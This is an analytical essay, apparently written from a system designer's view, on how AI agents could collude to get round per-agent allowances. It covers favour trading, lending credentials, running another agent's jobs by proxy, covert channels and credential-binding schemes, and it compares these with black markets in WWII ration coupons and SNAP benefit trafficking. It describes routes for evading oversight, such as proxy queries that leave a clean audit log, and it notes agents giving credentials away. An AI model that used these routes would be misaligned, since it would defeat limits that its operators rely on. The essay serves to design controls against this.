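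Copies can help or hinder the trading of favours. Agents running on the same model with similar work may be busy at the same times, which lowers p, since a favour requires one agent to be short of compute while another has some to spare. New copies also let an agent that has cheated return under a new name. Wolitzky describes a remedy in which newcomers must accept poor terms before established agents trust them, so an agent loses something by discarding a bad name. A similar delay can stop an agent from cheating one partner and moving straight to the next. Suppose two partners each need a favour in every period, with b = 10 and c = 4, and have a 99 per cent chance of surviving to the next period. The condition Wolitzky derives then requires new partners to hold back for only one period.

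Speed would seem to favour the colluders. If agents meet every second instead of every hour, very little is lost to discounting between one meeting and the next, and d is close to 1. But if their needs still arise at the same rate per hour, p falls as the periods get shorter. Write λ for the number of favours an agent needs per hour and r for the hourly rate at which it discounts the future, including the chance that it shuts down or loses its partner. With very short periods the condition becomes

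c ≤ (λ/r)(b − c).

The result does not depend on the length of a period. Meeting more often helps agents trade favours only if it also gives them more occasions for favours, as it may for agents that complete hundreds of small jobs in an hour. A designer who changed such agents' partners once a day would separate them only after they had had time for many exchanges. To have the effect shown in the table, the designer must change partners about as often as the agents need favours from one another.

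## Can one agent use its allowance on another's behalf?

Payments and favours give B a reason to help A. B can lend A the key that unlocks B's allowance, or keep the key and run A's job itself. The second method, proxy use, is much harder to prevent than lending.

### A limit of 100 queries

Suppose a database service allows each agent 100 queries a day and identifies agents by their keys. A needs 160 answers today and B needs 40. If B lends its key, A can send 100 queries with its own key and 60 with B's. The service's log shows 100 queries for each agent, but 60 of B's came from A's machine, and an investigator who compared keys with network addresses might notice. Lending the key also puts B at risk, because A could use up all of B's queries or misuse anything else the key opens.

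If B runs the job instead, A sends B its 60 extra questions, B puts them to the database with its own 40, and B sends back the answers. The log again shows 100 queries for each agent, but now every query comes from the right machine with the right key. An auditor who checks the log line by line will find that both agents obeyed the rule. Yet 60 of the 200 queries served an agent other than the one they were allotted to, a leakage of 30 per cent. The arrangement adds some delay and some extra messages. B also sees A's questions, and A has to trust B's answers.

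When the resource is information, proxy use can give agents more than a transfer would. Suppose each agent may look up only 100 records a day, a limit meant to stop it from learning more than that. If ten agents could transfer their queries, they could give one agent 1,000 records and leave the other nine with none. If each agent instead looks up a different 100 records and sends copies to the rest, all ten end up with 1,000. Publishers have the same problem with customers who pass on what they buy. Dwork, Lotspiech and Naor concluded in *Digital Signets* (1996) that this problem has no cryptographically secure solution without special tamper-proof hardware, because legitimate buyers can copy the material they have access to.

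### The argument from computer security

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions, which cover what it may do directly, from its authority, which also includes what it can bring about through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob doesn't. If Alice acts as Bob's proxy by sending him copies of the text, he gains the authority to read the file even though he still lacks permission, and neither of them breaks the system's rules. A ban on transfers controls permissions, although most reasons for such a ban concern authority.

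Laurie (2009) concludes in *Access Control (v0.1)* that it is "almost universally impossible" to stop a determined holder of a right from delegating it. If the two parties have any way to communicate, the holder can at least exercise the right on the other's behalf.

This argument assumes that B is willing to help, that the service cannot tell whose work it is doing, and that the result is still useful to A when it comes through B. For example, B's priority on a fast processor does not help A if sending B the job takes longer than waiting in the queue. Above all, the agents must be able to communicate.

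*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) examines this last assumption in systems based on capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. Most of these systems can limit the spread of access rights, although many researchers believed they could not. In them, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already holds another one that lets her send him messages, so a designer who doesn't trust Bob can withhold that one from her. If two groups of programs start with no connection between them, they can never acquire one, so no right can pass from one group to the other.

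A system can also let a channel carry data but not rights. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with an attack that Boebert described in 1984. Bob has a high security clearance, so he may read a low-security file but not write to it, which is meant to stop him leaking secrets. Alice, who has a low clearance, stores her own right to write to the file inside the file. Bob reads that right and can then use it to copy secrets into the file. The attack works only if the system cannot distinguish rights from ordinary data. Miller and colleagues point out that nearly all capability systems can distinguish them, so a designer can let Bob read Alice's data without letting him acquire her rights.

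A designer could use the same separation to stop B from lending its access rights to A. The separation would not stop B from running A's job, because the questions and answers are ordinary data. To prevent that, the designer has to cut or narrow the data channel.

### What a narrower channel prevents

Blocking direct messages between A and B is not enough if they can both write to a shared file or talk to the same third agent. They may also have covert channels, which are ways to signal through something not intended to carry messages, such as the timing of requests. Miller and Shapiro leave covert channels out of their analysis, which covers only the official rules of a system. Laurie considers them very hard to eliminate, so a designer may have to settle for making them slow.

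Suppose A and B can exchange only one bit per second, and each question in the database example takes 200 bytes and each answer 2,000. Sending all 60 questions and answers would take about 12 days, so A would do better to wait for tomorrow's allowance. But B could send a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes. A slow channel is therefore much better at preventing proxy use than lending, and the designer still needs a binding that makes the key useless to A.

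Some jobs also need very little communication. If both agents have the same data and B knows what A is trying to do, B could spend ten hours of compute comparing eight settings for a model and report the best one in three bits.

Limiting A and B to a one-way channel only partly stops B from using its allowance for A. If only A can send messages, B can't return answers from a database, but it can still do tasks that need no reply, such as deleting files or placing an order. If only B can send messages, A can't ask for anything, but B can still send whatever it expects A to want.

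### Making credentials costly to lend

Researchers have proposed several ways to tie a credential to its holder, and these differ in how well they prevent lending. None of them prevents B from running A's job, because B then uses its own credential in the normal way.

One way to discourage sharing is to make anyone who lends a credential reveal a valuable secret along with it. Lysyanskaya, Rivest and colleagues (1999), in *Pseudonym Systems*, noted that earlier anonymous credential systems gave people little reason not to share. Someone could buy one online subscription, for example, and let all their friends use it. Under the paper's scheme, nobody can share a credential without also sharing a master key, which might be the key they use to sign legal documents. Lysyanskaya and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prevent sharing, but it lets the borrower impersonate the lender. They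 credit Dwork and colleagues, among others, with the idea of relying on people's wish to protect a valuable secret. *Efficient Trace and Revoke Schemes* gives a simple example, in which each user's key contains sensitive information such as their credit card number.

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya point out in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (2001) that a suitable secret from outside the system does not always exist. They instead link all of a user's credentials within the system, so that anyone who lets a friend use one credential even once gives the friend all of them. A designer can combine the two approaches.

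This deters small loans more than large ones. In the running example, suppose B's key reveals a secret worth 1,000 to B, and B sees a 1 per cent chance that A will misuse it. B's expected loss is 10, so it would want at least 12 for a unit of compute it values at 2. A will pay no more than 9, so the deal fails. For ten units, A will pay up to 90 and B would want only 30, because it reveals the secret once, however much compute A uses. The deterrent is also weaker between agents that expect to trade again, because A has more to lose by misusing the secret.

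An AI agent has no bank account or legal signature of its own, so the secret would have to belong to its principal. The agent may not give enough weight to its principal's loss. If one principal runs both agents, that principal may lose nothing when they share a secret.

### Tokens that cannot change hands

A simpler kind of binding ties a token to a key, so that the user must also prove possession of the matching private key. Without it, anyone who has the token can use it, like cash. Laurie gives the example of HP's eSpeak system. The binding makes a stolen token useless by itself, but B can send A the private key as well. If the designer put the key in a device that never releases it, B would have to use the device for A each time, which takes nearly as much effort as running the job.

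Soulbound tokens, which Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin proposed in 2022, apply a similar idea to blockchains. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and whoever has an account's private key controls that account. The issuer permanently assigns a soulbound token to one account, as a kind of identity document. The owner cannot transfer the token to another account but can still share the account's key. The main obstacle to sharing is distrust, since a borrower could empty the account and an owner could keep using a key they had rented out.

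Secure hardware can remove this obstacle. In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) built a system that uses protected areas of computer processors to let people safely rent out or share an account, including any soulbound tokens in it. The rental leaves no direct trace on the ledger. To show that existing tokens were at risk, the researchers worked with Flashbots, a company that had issued soulbound tokens to its employees. Flashbots issued one to an account controlled by such hardware. The researchers could have sold access to the account, but they gave the account to a Flashbots employee instead.

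Austgen and colleagues recommend a countermeasure from *Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues. Before accepting an account, a service asks the holder to prove that it knows the full private key and can use the key for any purpose. If B can prove this, no hardware is restricting its use of the key, so A again can't be sure that B will keep to a rental agreement, which makes the account hard to rent.

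Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof shows someone knows the whole key, but not that this person is the registered owner. They argue that it should still deter bribery, because few people would expose a key that also controls their money. Producing the proof has required special equipment, and suggestions included old Bitcoin-mining machines. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) presents a version that could let honest users rely on standard hardware. The proof would still not stop two agents that already trust each other, because they don't need secure hardware to share a key.

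### Identity credentials for AI agents

Recent proposals for AI agents focus on establishing whom an agent represents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes credentials that let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has the permissions it needs. The survey *AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that link an agent to the person or organisation that owns it and leave a chain of accountability that an auditor can follow.

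Such a credential would help an investigator find B's principal, but it would not reveal that B sent a particular query for A, because everything in it would still be true. The agent is B, B represents its principal, and B's permissions cover the query. The credential also doesn't prevent lending if B holds the secret behind it, because B could give A that secret. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from an industry group called the Decentralized Identity Foundation, doubt that agents based on language models can keep secrets at all. In some tests, agents have given credentials away.

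A more effective way to prevent lending is to keep the secret from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials and checks that an agent has the right to make a request before carrying it out. A proof of complete knowledge, which requires an agent to know its whole key, is unnecessary here because B has no key to rent out. The intermediary does need a reliable way to recognise B, or A could claim to be B.

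The system in *Provable Authority* (2026) issues a separate credential for each transaction. Before issuing one, it checks the agent's authority and reserves the necessary amount from the agent's per-transaction and total limits. Each credential works only once, so B can't give A a reusable credential for B's allowance. But if B requests a transaction that A wants, the system will approve it as long as it is within B's limits.

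### Why a flat ban on proxy use is hard to write

Since these credentials don't prevent proxy use, a designer might forbid it directly with a rule such as "No agent may spend its allowance on another agent's work." Taken literally, this rule would stop agents from talking to one another, because B uses its own tokens whenever it reads a message from A and replies. It would also make some agents useless, such as one that spends its whole allowance testing the code that other agents write.

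An exception for tasks that B's principal has assigned would be hard to apply, because principals often assign broad goals. If B's goal is to help a team finish a software release on time, running A's overdue tests might well be part of that. Agents of different principals also have legitimate reasons to work for each other. For example, a hotel's booking agent spends tokens answering questions from travellers' agents, which is what the hotel wants. Whether B is doing its job or returning a favour depends on why it ran the query, and the log entry would be the same in either case.

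It may not be clear what counts as another agent. Goldreich and colleagues studied a simpler case in *Self-Delegation with Controlled Propagation*, where a traveller creates a temporary key for a laptop to avoid carrying a more important one. Their schemes let users delegate rights to themselves but not safely to others, which makes sense for a laptop that acts for its owner. But AI agents often divide a job among helpers that run for a few seconds. If each helper counts as another agent, the ban prevents ordinary work. If helpers count as part of the agent using them, B could register A as a helper and let A use B's allowance without breaking the ban.

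Strict limits on delegation can also make a system less secure, as the computer scientist Alan Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*. Suppose someone has permission to read and change a database but may not delegate either right. They want to run a program that they don't fully trust and that only needs to read the database. Since they can't give it read-only permission, they may give it their own credential, which also lets it make changes. A limit on how many times a permission can be passed on may also break a business partner's system when the partner adds a security check that needs one more step.

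Bucci and colleagues similarly warn that people can get around such limits by sharing credentials or by making requests on each other's behalf, and that only the most restrictive environments can prevent this. Both methods leave an audit trail that does not show who was responsible. Karp would replace the flat ban with a request that users not delegate, or delegate only under a stated policy. They could break the rule if they gave a reason, and the system would log each exception.

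This advice suits people who want to follow the rules and sometimes can't. It offers less protection against colluding agents, which have no reason to report themselves. Bucci and colleagues also expect agents to ignore restrictions on delegation that get in the way of a task. Karp is mainly concerned with access rights, and an owner who lets someone else read a database can still read it. But if B runs a query for A from a fixed allowance, B has one fewer query left.

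An official way to delegate would still help, because the system could count the work against the allowance of the agent that asked for it. If A's 60 extra queries counted against its own allowance, much as an agent in *Concordat* pays for a task it hands over, A would be limited to 100 queries however many agents worked for it. The designer could then narrow the ban to undeclared work that agents do for each other. To enforce even this narrower ban, the designer would need evidence of whom each query was for, which a meter that only counts B's queries can't provide.

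## What happened to ration coupons in the Second World War?

During the Second World War, the British and American governments gave each person an allowance of scarce goods and made it illegal to sell or give away that allowance. People evaded the ban in all the ways agents A and B could use. They sold each other coupons, shopkeepers kept goods aside for regular customers, and anyone could buy a ration and pass it on.

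### Coupons as a second currency

To buy rationed goods, a customer needed both a coupon and cash, and the government usually controlled the price. Britain began to ration food in January 1940, and for most basic foods each person had to register with a particular shop. The government supplied the shop with enough for its registered customers, and the shopkeeper cancelled a coupon in the customer's ration book at each purchase. An official guide reproduced in *Rationing in the UK* (2022) calls this "ordinary rationing", in which a consumer may have only a fixed quantity of each food in a fixed period.

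Clothes rationing, which began in June 1941, gave people more choice. Each person had 66 coupons a year to use at any clothes shop, and each garment required a set number of coupons. Officials called this points rationing and later extended it to some foods. From 1942 the clothing ration was equivalent to 48 coupons a year. Hargreaves and Gowing (1952), in *Civil Industry and Trade*, a volume of the British official history, calculate that this allowed a man to buy a pair of shoes every eight months, a shirt every twenty months and an overcoat every seven years, along with a few other garments.

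In the United States, the Office of Price Administration issued ration books to about 130 million people. *Rationing in World War II* (1946), the office's own account, describes coupons for sugar and shoes that were the same for everyone, points for meat and processed food, and petrol coupons that varied with the driver's needs. About 100,000 volunteers on local boards ran much of the system. Shoppers could generally use their coupons and points at any shop.

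To get new stock, a shop had to give its wholesaler the coupons it had collected, and the wholesaler passed them on to the manufacturer. The Americans called this "flowback". Without it, a shop could have ignored coupons and sold to anyone it liked.

The British order of May 1941 made clothing coupons non-transferable, with exceptions such as transfers between traders. It was illegal to sell coupons, barter them or give them as presents, according to the historian Mark Roodhouse's *Rationing returns*. But members of a household could pool theirs, as Roodhouse's *Memorandum submitted to the Environmental Audit Select Committee inquiry* (2007) notes. In a wartime government survey of workers, MOI Digital's *Pooling of Clothing Coupons in Families*, 70 per cent of the men and 53 per cent of the women said their families pooled coupons. Women in iron and steel works received an average of 28.5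 coupons from their families, while the workers in the survey gave their families no more than one on average. Allowing pooling therefore let coupons go to people whose work wore out their clothes, and it spared the government from trying to police transfers within the home.

### Ways round the ban

Roodhouse reports that the largest of the British black markets in unwanted coupons and rations was in clothing coupons. Working-class women with large families sold their spare coupons to fellow workers or to the middle-class women whose houses they cleaned. The jazz trumpeter John Basnett made a good living for more than a year by buying coupons in pubs for sixpence or a shilling each and selling them in better-off districts for three or three and a half shillings. A trade through Basnett made sense only if the buyer valued the coupon at at least three times what the seller would accept. Friends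 and colleagues had no middleman to pay, so they could trade when their valuations were much closer.

A clothing coupon was tied to its owner mainly by the book it came in. Customers were not allowed to offer loose coupons except when they ordered by post, so in principle a shop assistant saw the whole book and cut the coupons out. The Wartime Social Survey's *Investigation into Retailers' Difficulties* interviewed staff at 988 shops in eleven areas in August 1941. Only 39 per cent said that none of their customers brought loose coupons, and 19 per cent said that more than a fifth did. In Liverpool, the latter figure was 39 per cent.

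Most of the reasons the shops gave for customers using loose coupons were innocent. Some customers found them more convenient, some were pooling them within the family, and others had left their books with a grocer or housekeeper. The government had introduced clothes rationing in secret, before it could distribute clothing books, so people first used spare margarine coupons from their food books, and one book had to serve two shops. The survey suggested that the new clothing cards would remove nearly 60 per cent of the stated reasons for preferring loose coupons. Until then, anyone who had bought coupons had a believable excuse for presenting them loose. American shops were also supposed to accept only stamps that they tore out themselves, but customers could say that the stamps had fallen out.

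People could also obtain extra coupons by claiming to have lost their books. According to Hansard (1947), the record of British parliamentary debates, officials replaced 421,815 clothing books in 1946 and issued vouchers in place of about 60,000 more. Owners later returned about 30,000. The minister, Stafford Cripps, said he could not ensure that the rest went unused. Officials sometimes refused claims. Hansard (1943) records that a woman in Abertillery, Wales, received 206 coupons to replace five of her family's books, which had been lost. When she applied again the next year, an officer visited to investigate, found no satisfactory explanation and refused her claim.

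Criminals also stole and forged coupons. An article from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, describes gangs that robbed Office of Price Administration (OPA) offices, printed counterfeit coupons and hijacked lorries. The OPA printed its coupons with a phosphorescent ink that showed only under a special lamp, and claimed that forgers could not copy the paper. The ink helped inspectors, but petrol pump attendants were unlikely to have such a lamp. A wartime film preserved by CriticalPast recommends simpler checks, such as refusing loose coupons and comparing the car's number plate with the ration book. *The Black Market* (2015), from Automobile and American Life, explains that the OPA later added serial numbers to some petrol coupons and asked drivers to sign them. These measures tied coupons more closely to the people who held them.

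Shopkeepers could break the rules without any coupon changing hands. Indiana University's *Black Markets during World War II*, a chapter written by students, quotes a government film whose narrator says the most common black-market deals were between butchers and their regular customers. The butcher and the customer were well placed to trade favours because they met every week, each could remember what the other had done, and neither wanted to report the other. As EBSCO's *Black market in the 1940s* points out, even a dissatisfied customer was unlikely to complain, because that meant admitting an offence.

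People sometimes used exemptions to get around rationing. At the street market in Romford, near London, traders sold new clothes as "second-hand", according to Spartacus Educational. Second-hand clothes were at first exempt from rationing, but within weeks the government limited the exemption to cheap ones. People also made dresses from unrationed furnishing fabric until the government rationed most of that too, according to Hargreaves and Gowing.

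### How much leaked

The few British figures on lost coupons and goods show small losses. In the first eight months of 1943, people reported losing about 1 per cent of the annual issue of clothing books, according to Hansard (1943). Many of those losses must have been genuine. In the six months to March 1944, the government gave traders about 2.75 million coupons to cover goods lost in transit, which Hansard puts at less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the rationed goods supplied to the home market. Neither figure includes sales of genuine coupons or favours by shopkeepers, which left officials nothing to count.

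In *Rationing returns*, Roodhouse concludes from indirect evidence that many people who could have broken the rules chose not to. He notes that people always had a significant surplus of unspent coupons, and argues that a fully developed black market would have used them up. The surplus is consistent with restraint, but some coupons may have gone unspent for other reasons. Only 56 per cent of shops in the 1941 survey said they could generally get stock without difficulty, so some customers may have found nothing they wanted to buy. Others may have been unable to find a buyer for their coupons.

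American estimates are higher but harder to interpret. The students' chapter cites a Department of Agriculture figure that 20 per cent of all meat reached the black market. It also reports that 90 per cent of wholesale and slaughterhouse transactions in meat were above the legal price. The two figures must measure different things. A butcher who overcharged but collected the right stamps broke the price rules without changing anyone's ration. If the 20 per cent includes overcharging, the share of meat that people obtained without stamps was lower.

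The apparent size of Britain's black market also depends on how it is defined. In *Black Market Britain*, Roodhouse argues that evasion was widespread but did not undermine rationing. Naylor (2015), reviewing the book, suspects that this is right but finds the evidence hard to assess, because Roodhouse separates a "black" market from a "grey" one of swaps and favours without drawing a clear line between them. Counting paid favours as grey makes the black market look smaller. Naylor also thinks the illegal trade should be judged by how much it took from the war effort, rather than by how it redistributed goods among civilians.

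The record of penalties is clearer for the United States. The Office of Price Administration imposed 259,966 sanctions between February 1941 and May 1947, and one business in fifteen faced charges, according to the Independent Institute. More than 4,000 petrol stations lost their licences and 32,500 drivers lost their coupons, according to Automobile and American Life. If every business had cheated, each would have had a one in fifteen chance of being charged, and the penalty would have had to be fifteen times the gain to deter cheating. Losing the right to sell petrol could easily cost a station that much, but most sanctions were probably lighter. If only some businesses cheated, those that did faced a higher chance of being charged.

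In Britain, ministers and courts overlooked many small offences but made examples of some famous people, according to a review in the London Review of Books, *Black Market Britain 1939-55*. The actor and composer Ivor Novello, for instance, went to prison for four weeks for misusing petrol coupons. The review adds that the government lacked the resources to police the rules properly and that overzealous inspectors had to be restrained. Roodhouse's memorandum reports that undercover work against minor offences and harsh sentences for technical ones threatened public support for food rationing between 1942 and 1944.

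### One shop or any shop

Different people tended to evade each of the two British systems. Under registration, a bacon coupon was of little use to a stranger, because only the shop where its owner had registered would accept it. But the shopkeeper received bacon for every registered customer, including those who couldn't afford their full ration or didn't want it. The shopkeeper knew who these customers were and could sell their share to somebody else. A customer could also buy the full ration and sell the bacon, which is the same as proxy use by an AI agent. Registration did nothing to prevent this, although small amounts of perishable food were not very convenient to resell.

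When people could spend their coupons anywhere, customers, thieves and forgers became the source of leakage. A clothing coupon was worth the same to anyone who held it, so it was worth buying or stealing. This probably explains why clothing coupons had the largest black market, though clothes also cost more and last longer than bacon. No study has measured how much of the same good leaked under each system. Registration seems to have been better at preventing coupon sales, but it gave shopkeepers more power and customers less choice.

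A designer who ties an agent's allowance to one server would face the same trade-off. Other agents could no longer use the allowance elsewhere, but the server's operator would decide what happened to any unused part.

### Coupon banks

Neither government could watch every sale, so both checked the coupons as they moved back up the supply chain. Suppose a butcher receives 100 pounds of meat and sells 10 pounds without coupons. The butcher then has coupons for only 90 pounds to hand over, and can buy only 90 pounds next time. To buy 100 pounds again, the butcher must find coupons for another 10 pounds, perhaps from customers who didn't use theirs or from a thief or forger. *The Black Market* (2009), an earlier version of the petrol article, quotes two economists who call this flowback of coupons the principal control on the distribution of petrol. In the film about petrol coupons, the dealer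 asks the agency for help after the distributor refuses to deliver more.

The checks depended on accurate counting, which was difficult with so many small pieces of paper. Hargreaves and Gowing describe the original British arrangement for clothing. Shops took packets of coupons to the Post Office and received vouchers worth 500 coupons each to send to their suppliers. The Post Office sent the sealed packets, without counting the coupons, to the Board of Trade, the ministry in charge of clothes rationing, which checked a sample and had the coupons pulped. A shop could put too few coupons in a packet and would probably not be caught.

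The economist Brian Reddaway devised a better system, in which shops, wholesalers and manufacturers each opened a coupon account at their bank. A shop deposited its coupons and wrote coupon cheques to its suppliers, much as it did with money. The Americans also introduced this system, known as ration banking. At first their banks destroyed deposited coupons, and with them any evidence of forgery. After counterfeiting grew, the banks sent the coupons for some goods to eight regional centres, where inspectors looked for forged and stolen ones.

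The British also limited how much cloth manufacturers could supply, and kept these limits for a time after clothes rationing began. Hargreaves and Gowing say that the limits were partly a safeguard against forgery. If someone had printed a million false coupons, shoppers would have had more coupons than clothes to spend them on, but manufacturers could not have made much more for the home market. Total sales would therefore not have risen much, though honest shoppers might have found the shelves empty.

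Manufacturers exchanged the coupons they received for cloth. They received as many coupons for a small dress as for a large one but used less cloth to make it, so makers of small sizes could accumulate spare coupons and might sell them, while makers of large sizes ran short. The Board of Trade considered having its accountants inspect the makers' records, but this would have added 10,000 firms to the workload of an already overstretched service. It settled for giving extra coupons to manufacturers in difficulty.

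Britain seems to have had less evasion than the United States. Mills and Rockoff (1987), in *Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom*, compare evasion of price controls rather than of rationing itself. They attribute most of the difference to Britain's control of every stage of production, narrower range of products and greater spending on enforcement. Rockoff (1981), in *The Response of the Giant Corporations to Wage and Price Controls*, found that large American companies complied well, but that this depended partly on controls over the allocation of goods. American meat was harder to control. If 90 per cent of wholesale deals broke the price rules, the illegal trade began before the meat reached the shops where customers were supposed to hand over their stamps.

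Coupon banking could not detect the sale of a genuine coupon from one shopper to another. When Basnett's customers spent the coupons he had sold them, the shop deposited genuine coupons that matched the clothes it had sold, so every account balanced. The government could therefore control the total amount of clothing people bought much better than who bought it. The database in the earlier example has the same problem, because its count of B's queries is correct even when the answers are for A.

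### Fairness and hunger

Roodhouse thinks the police found the ban on transferring coupons impossible to enforce effectively. He attributes much of the public's restraint to a belief that rationing was fair. The Minister of Food, Lord Woolton, thought success depended on "fair shares and fair play". People accepted the rules as long as shops could supply their full ration and the authorities punished those who ignored the system. Even those who broke the rules tended to take only what they felt entitled to. Many saw little wrong in swapping a spare coupon, since that did not deprive anyone else of their ration.

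The Board of Trade set the clothing ration for 1942–43 at about 50 coupons. A ration of 60 would have exceeded the available supplies, leaving some people with coupons they couldn't use. Officials thought that anything much below 50 would cause real hardship and many individual appeals.

In occupied France, an adult's official ration provided about 1,080 calories a day, while a man needed around 2,200, and shops often lacked the stock to supply even the ration. The German authorities took large quantities of French produce, and the Vichy government, which collaborated with them, ran the rationing system. Mouré's *Marché Noir* describes the black market as an essential means of survival and finds that collaboration over food seriously damaged Vichy's legitimacy.

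People at every stage of the food supply took part in the illegal trade. Farmers withheld part of their produce from the official collections, and railway workers used their free travel to smuggle food. At the height of the trade, as many as 2,000 people a day cycled into the countryside of Ardèche, in southern France, to buy food from farms. Black and grey markets came to account for around 30 per cent of French agricultural production. Retailers, producers and better-off consumers all gained from evading the controls and pretended to obey them, as Mouré explains in *The Rutabaga Game* (2023). The authorities rarely recorded offences in shops.

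Vichy officials issued more than a million black-market citations in four years, but in March 1942 the government in effect began to tolerate small-scale trade and concentrated on large traffickers. The Catholic Church also stopped condemning people who bought food illegally to survive. Penalties could do little to deter people who would go hungry if they obeyed the law.

The French case does not show whether hunger or low legitimacy mattered more, because people faced both at once. The Liberation in 1944 replaced Vichy with a much more popular government, but shortages and the black market continued until 1949, which suggests that hunger mattered in its own right. There is weaker evidence from Britain that legitimacy mattered too. The London Review of Books describes growing impatience with rationing after the war, when Britain no longer had an enemy to justify it, although Naylor finds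 that Roodhouse's account of this period rests more on supposition than on fact.

AI agents may have no sense of fairness to restrain them, but a designer can still avoid the French mistake of setting rations too low. Agents that need twice their allowance to finish their assigned work have a strong reason to look for more. Setting allowances closer to what the work requires reduces the gain from trading, and so reduces the penalty needed to prevent it.

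### Were the shares still more equal?

A large black market does not by itself mean that rationing failed, because governments wanted to keep scarce goods from going only to those who could pay the most, and rationing could still do that. Suppose that some fraction of a good is sold on the black market, that the richest fifth of people buy all of that fraction, and that everybody shares the rest equally. The table shows how much each person would receive, where 100 is an equal share of the total supply.

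| Share of the good that leaks | Each person in the richest fifth | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | 99 |
| 5% | 120 | 95 |
| 20% | 180 | 80 |
| 30% | 220 | 70 |

At 20 per cent, the estimate for American meat, the richest people would have more than twice as much as the others. But everyone else would still get 80 per cent of an equal share if they could afford the controlled price, and a free market guarantees no such minimum. The actual distribution was probably more equal than these assumptions imply, because some illegal meat went to ordinary regular customers and some of the 20 per cent may have been overpriced meat sold for the proper stamps.

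In Britain during the First World War, shortages raised food and fuel prices before rationing began, and poorer families suffered most. Roodhouse reports that rationing improved the situation dramatically. Price controls without rationing were not enough. After the Second World War, the American government ended most rationing but kept many price limits, and scarce goods went to "the swift and knowing", as Time put it, who were not always the most honest or deserving.

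Health data also suggest that poorer people in Britain ate better during the war. Infant mortality fell, and life expectancy rose, excluding deaths from the fighting. History in Focus reports general agreement that food rationing improved the nation's health and that the black market never seriously threatened the system. Rationing was only one cause. The government also spent £145 million on food subsidies in 1942–43 and provided cheap milk for young children and pregnant women, while nearly full employment gave poor families more money for food.

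Richer people could also get more food and better clothes legally. They could eat in restaurants without giving up coupons, although from 1942 the government limited a meal to three courses and five shillings. Works canteens and cheap public restaurants gave many workers a similar advantage. A rich customer could spend the same number of coupons on a better coat that would last longer, so equal clothing rations would have led to unequal wardrobes even if nobody had sold coupons. Hargreaves and Gowing explain that the poor had been used to buying cheap clothes often, which was a bad way to use coupons.

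## How much food-benefit fraud survives electronic cards and identity checks?

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, gives low-income Americans a monthly allowance for food only. In the 2017 fiscal year it provided about $64 billion to some 42 million people. Recipients are not allowed to sell their benefits, but official estimates since 1993 suggest that they sell between one and four cents of every dollar. Over the same period the government replaced paper coupons with electronic cards, so SNAP offers a rough test of how far tying benefits more closely to their recipients can reduce illegal sales.

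### One sale in dollars

Recipients pay at shops authorised by the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), using an Electronic Benefits Transfer card, which works like a debit card and has a PIN. The USDA calls selling benefits "trafficking". *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives an example in which a shop charges $100 to a customer's card, hands over $50 in cash instead of food, and collects $100 from the government.

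To see who gains, suppose that $100 of groceries costs the shop $75 to buy in.

| | Honest sale | Trafficked sale |
|---|---|---|
| Customer receives | $100 of food | $50 in cash |
| Government pays the shop | $100 | $100 |
| Shop gives up | Food that cost it $75 | $50 in cash |
| Shop keeps | $25 | $50 |

The shop makes $25 more than it would have from an honest sale. The customer gains only if $50 in cash is worth more to them than $100 of food, perhaps because the rent is due. Macaluso (2003), in *The Extent of Trafficking in The Food Stamp Program*, thinks few people would accept such a price unless they needed cash desperately. The government pays $100 either way, so it loses no money, but the benefit no longer buys the food it was meant to.

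The shop can also make the trade indirectly. It pays the customer $50 to use the card, buys $100 of goods with it at another shop, and puts them on its own shelves. The second shop's staff may not know that anything is wrong.

### The official estimates

The USDA has published eight estimates of trafficking. Macaluso reports the first three, and Wilson (2021) reports the other five in *The Extent of Trafficking in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*.

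| Period | Cents trafficked per dollar of benefits | Share of shops that trafficked |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 3.8 | – |
| 1996–98 | 3.5 | 11.7% |
| 1999–2002 | 2.5 | 9.3% |
| 2002–05 | 1.0 | 7.4% |
| 2006–08 | 1.0 | 8.2% |
| 2009–11 | 1.3 | 10.5% |
| 2012–14 | 1.5 | 11.8% |
| 2015–17 | 2.0 | 14.3% |

The USDA changed its method, so the early and late figures are only roughly comparable. The figure for 1999–2002 includes cases that officials found in card records and would be 1.8 cents without them. Wilson also calculates the last figure under a narrower definition, which counts a shop only if the USDA expelled it explicitly for trafficking and the decision survived any appeal. That lowers the rate to 1.6 cents, or about $1.0 billion a year instead of $1.3 billion.

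One shop in seven traffics but only one benefit dollar in fifty is trafficked, because nearly all the offending shops are small. In 2015–17, small shops took about 15 per cent of SNAP spending but accounted for more than 95 per cent of the estimated trafficking. Small groceries trafficked about 22 cents per dollar, and supermarkets less than a tenth of a cent. The rate was also higher in poor areas, at 5.8 cents per dollar (2.3 under the narrower definition) where more than 30 per cent of households were poor, compared with about 0.5 where fewer than 10 per cent were. This fits Macaluso's view that people sell benefits when they are short of cash.

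No estimate covers any year after 2017. In July 2025, according to GAO, officials were still deciding when to carry out the next study.

### How the USDA calculates them

The USDA estimates illegal sales by starting with shops it has investigated, because it cannot count the sales directly. Investigators pose as customers and try to sell benefits. A computer system also searches card records for suspicious patterns, and officials ask the shops to explain them.

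The investigated shops are more likely than most to be dishonest, so the USDA reweights them to resemble all authorised shops. The weights depend on the type of shop, its ownership, its volume of SNAP sales, and how poor and how urban its neighbourhood is. For example, if supermarkets made up 13 per cent of all authorised shops but only 2 per cent of those investigated, each investigated supermarket would count 6.5 times. The USDA then assumes that trafficking accounted for 90 per cent of SNAP sales at a small shop caught doing it, and 40 per cent at a large one.

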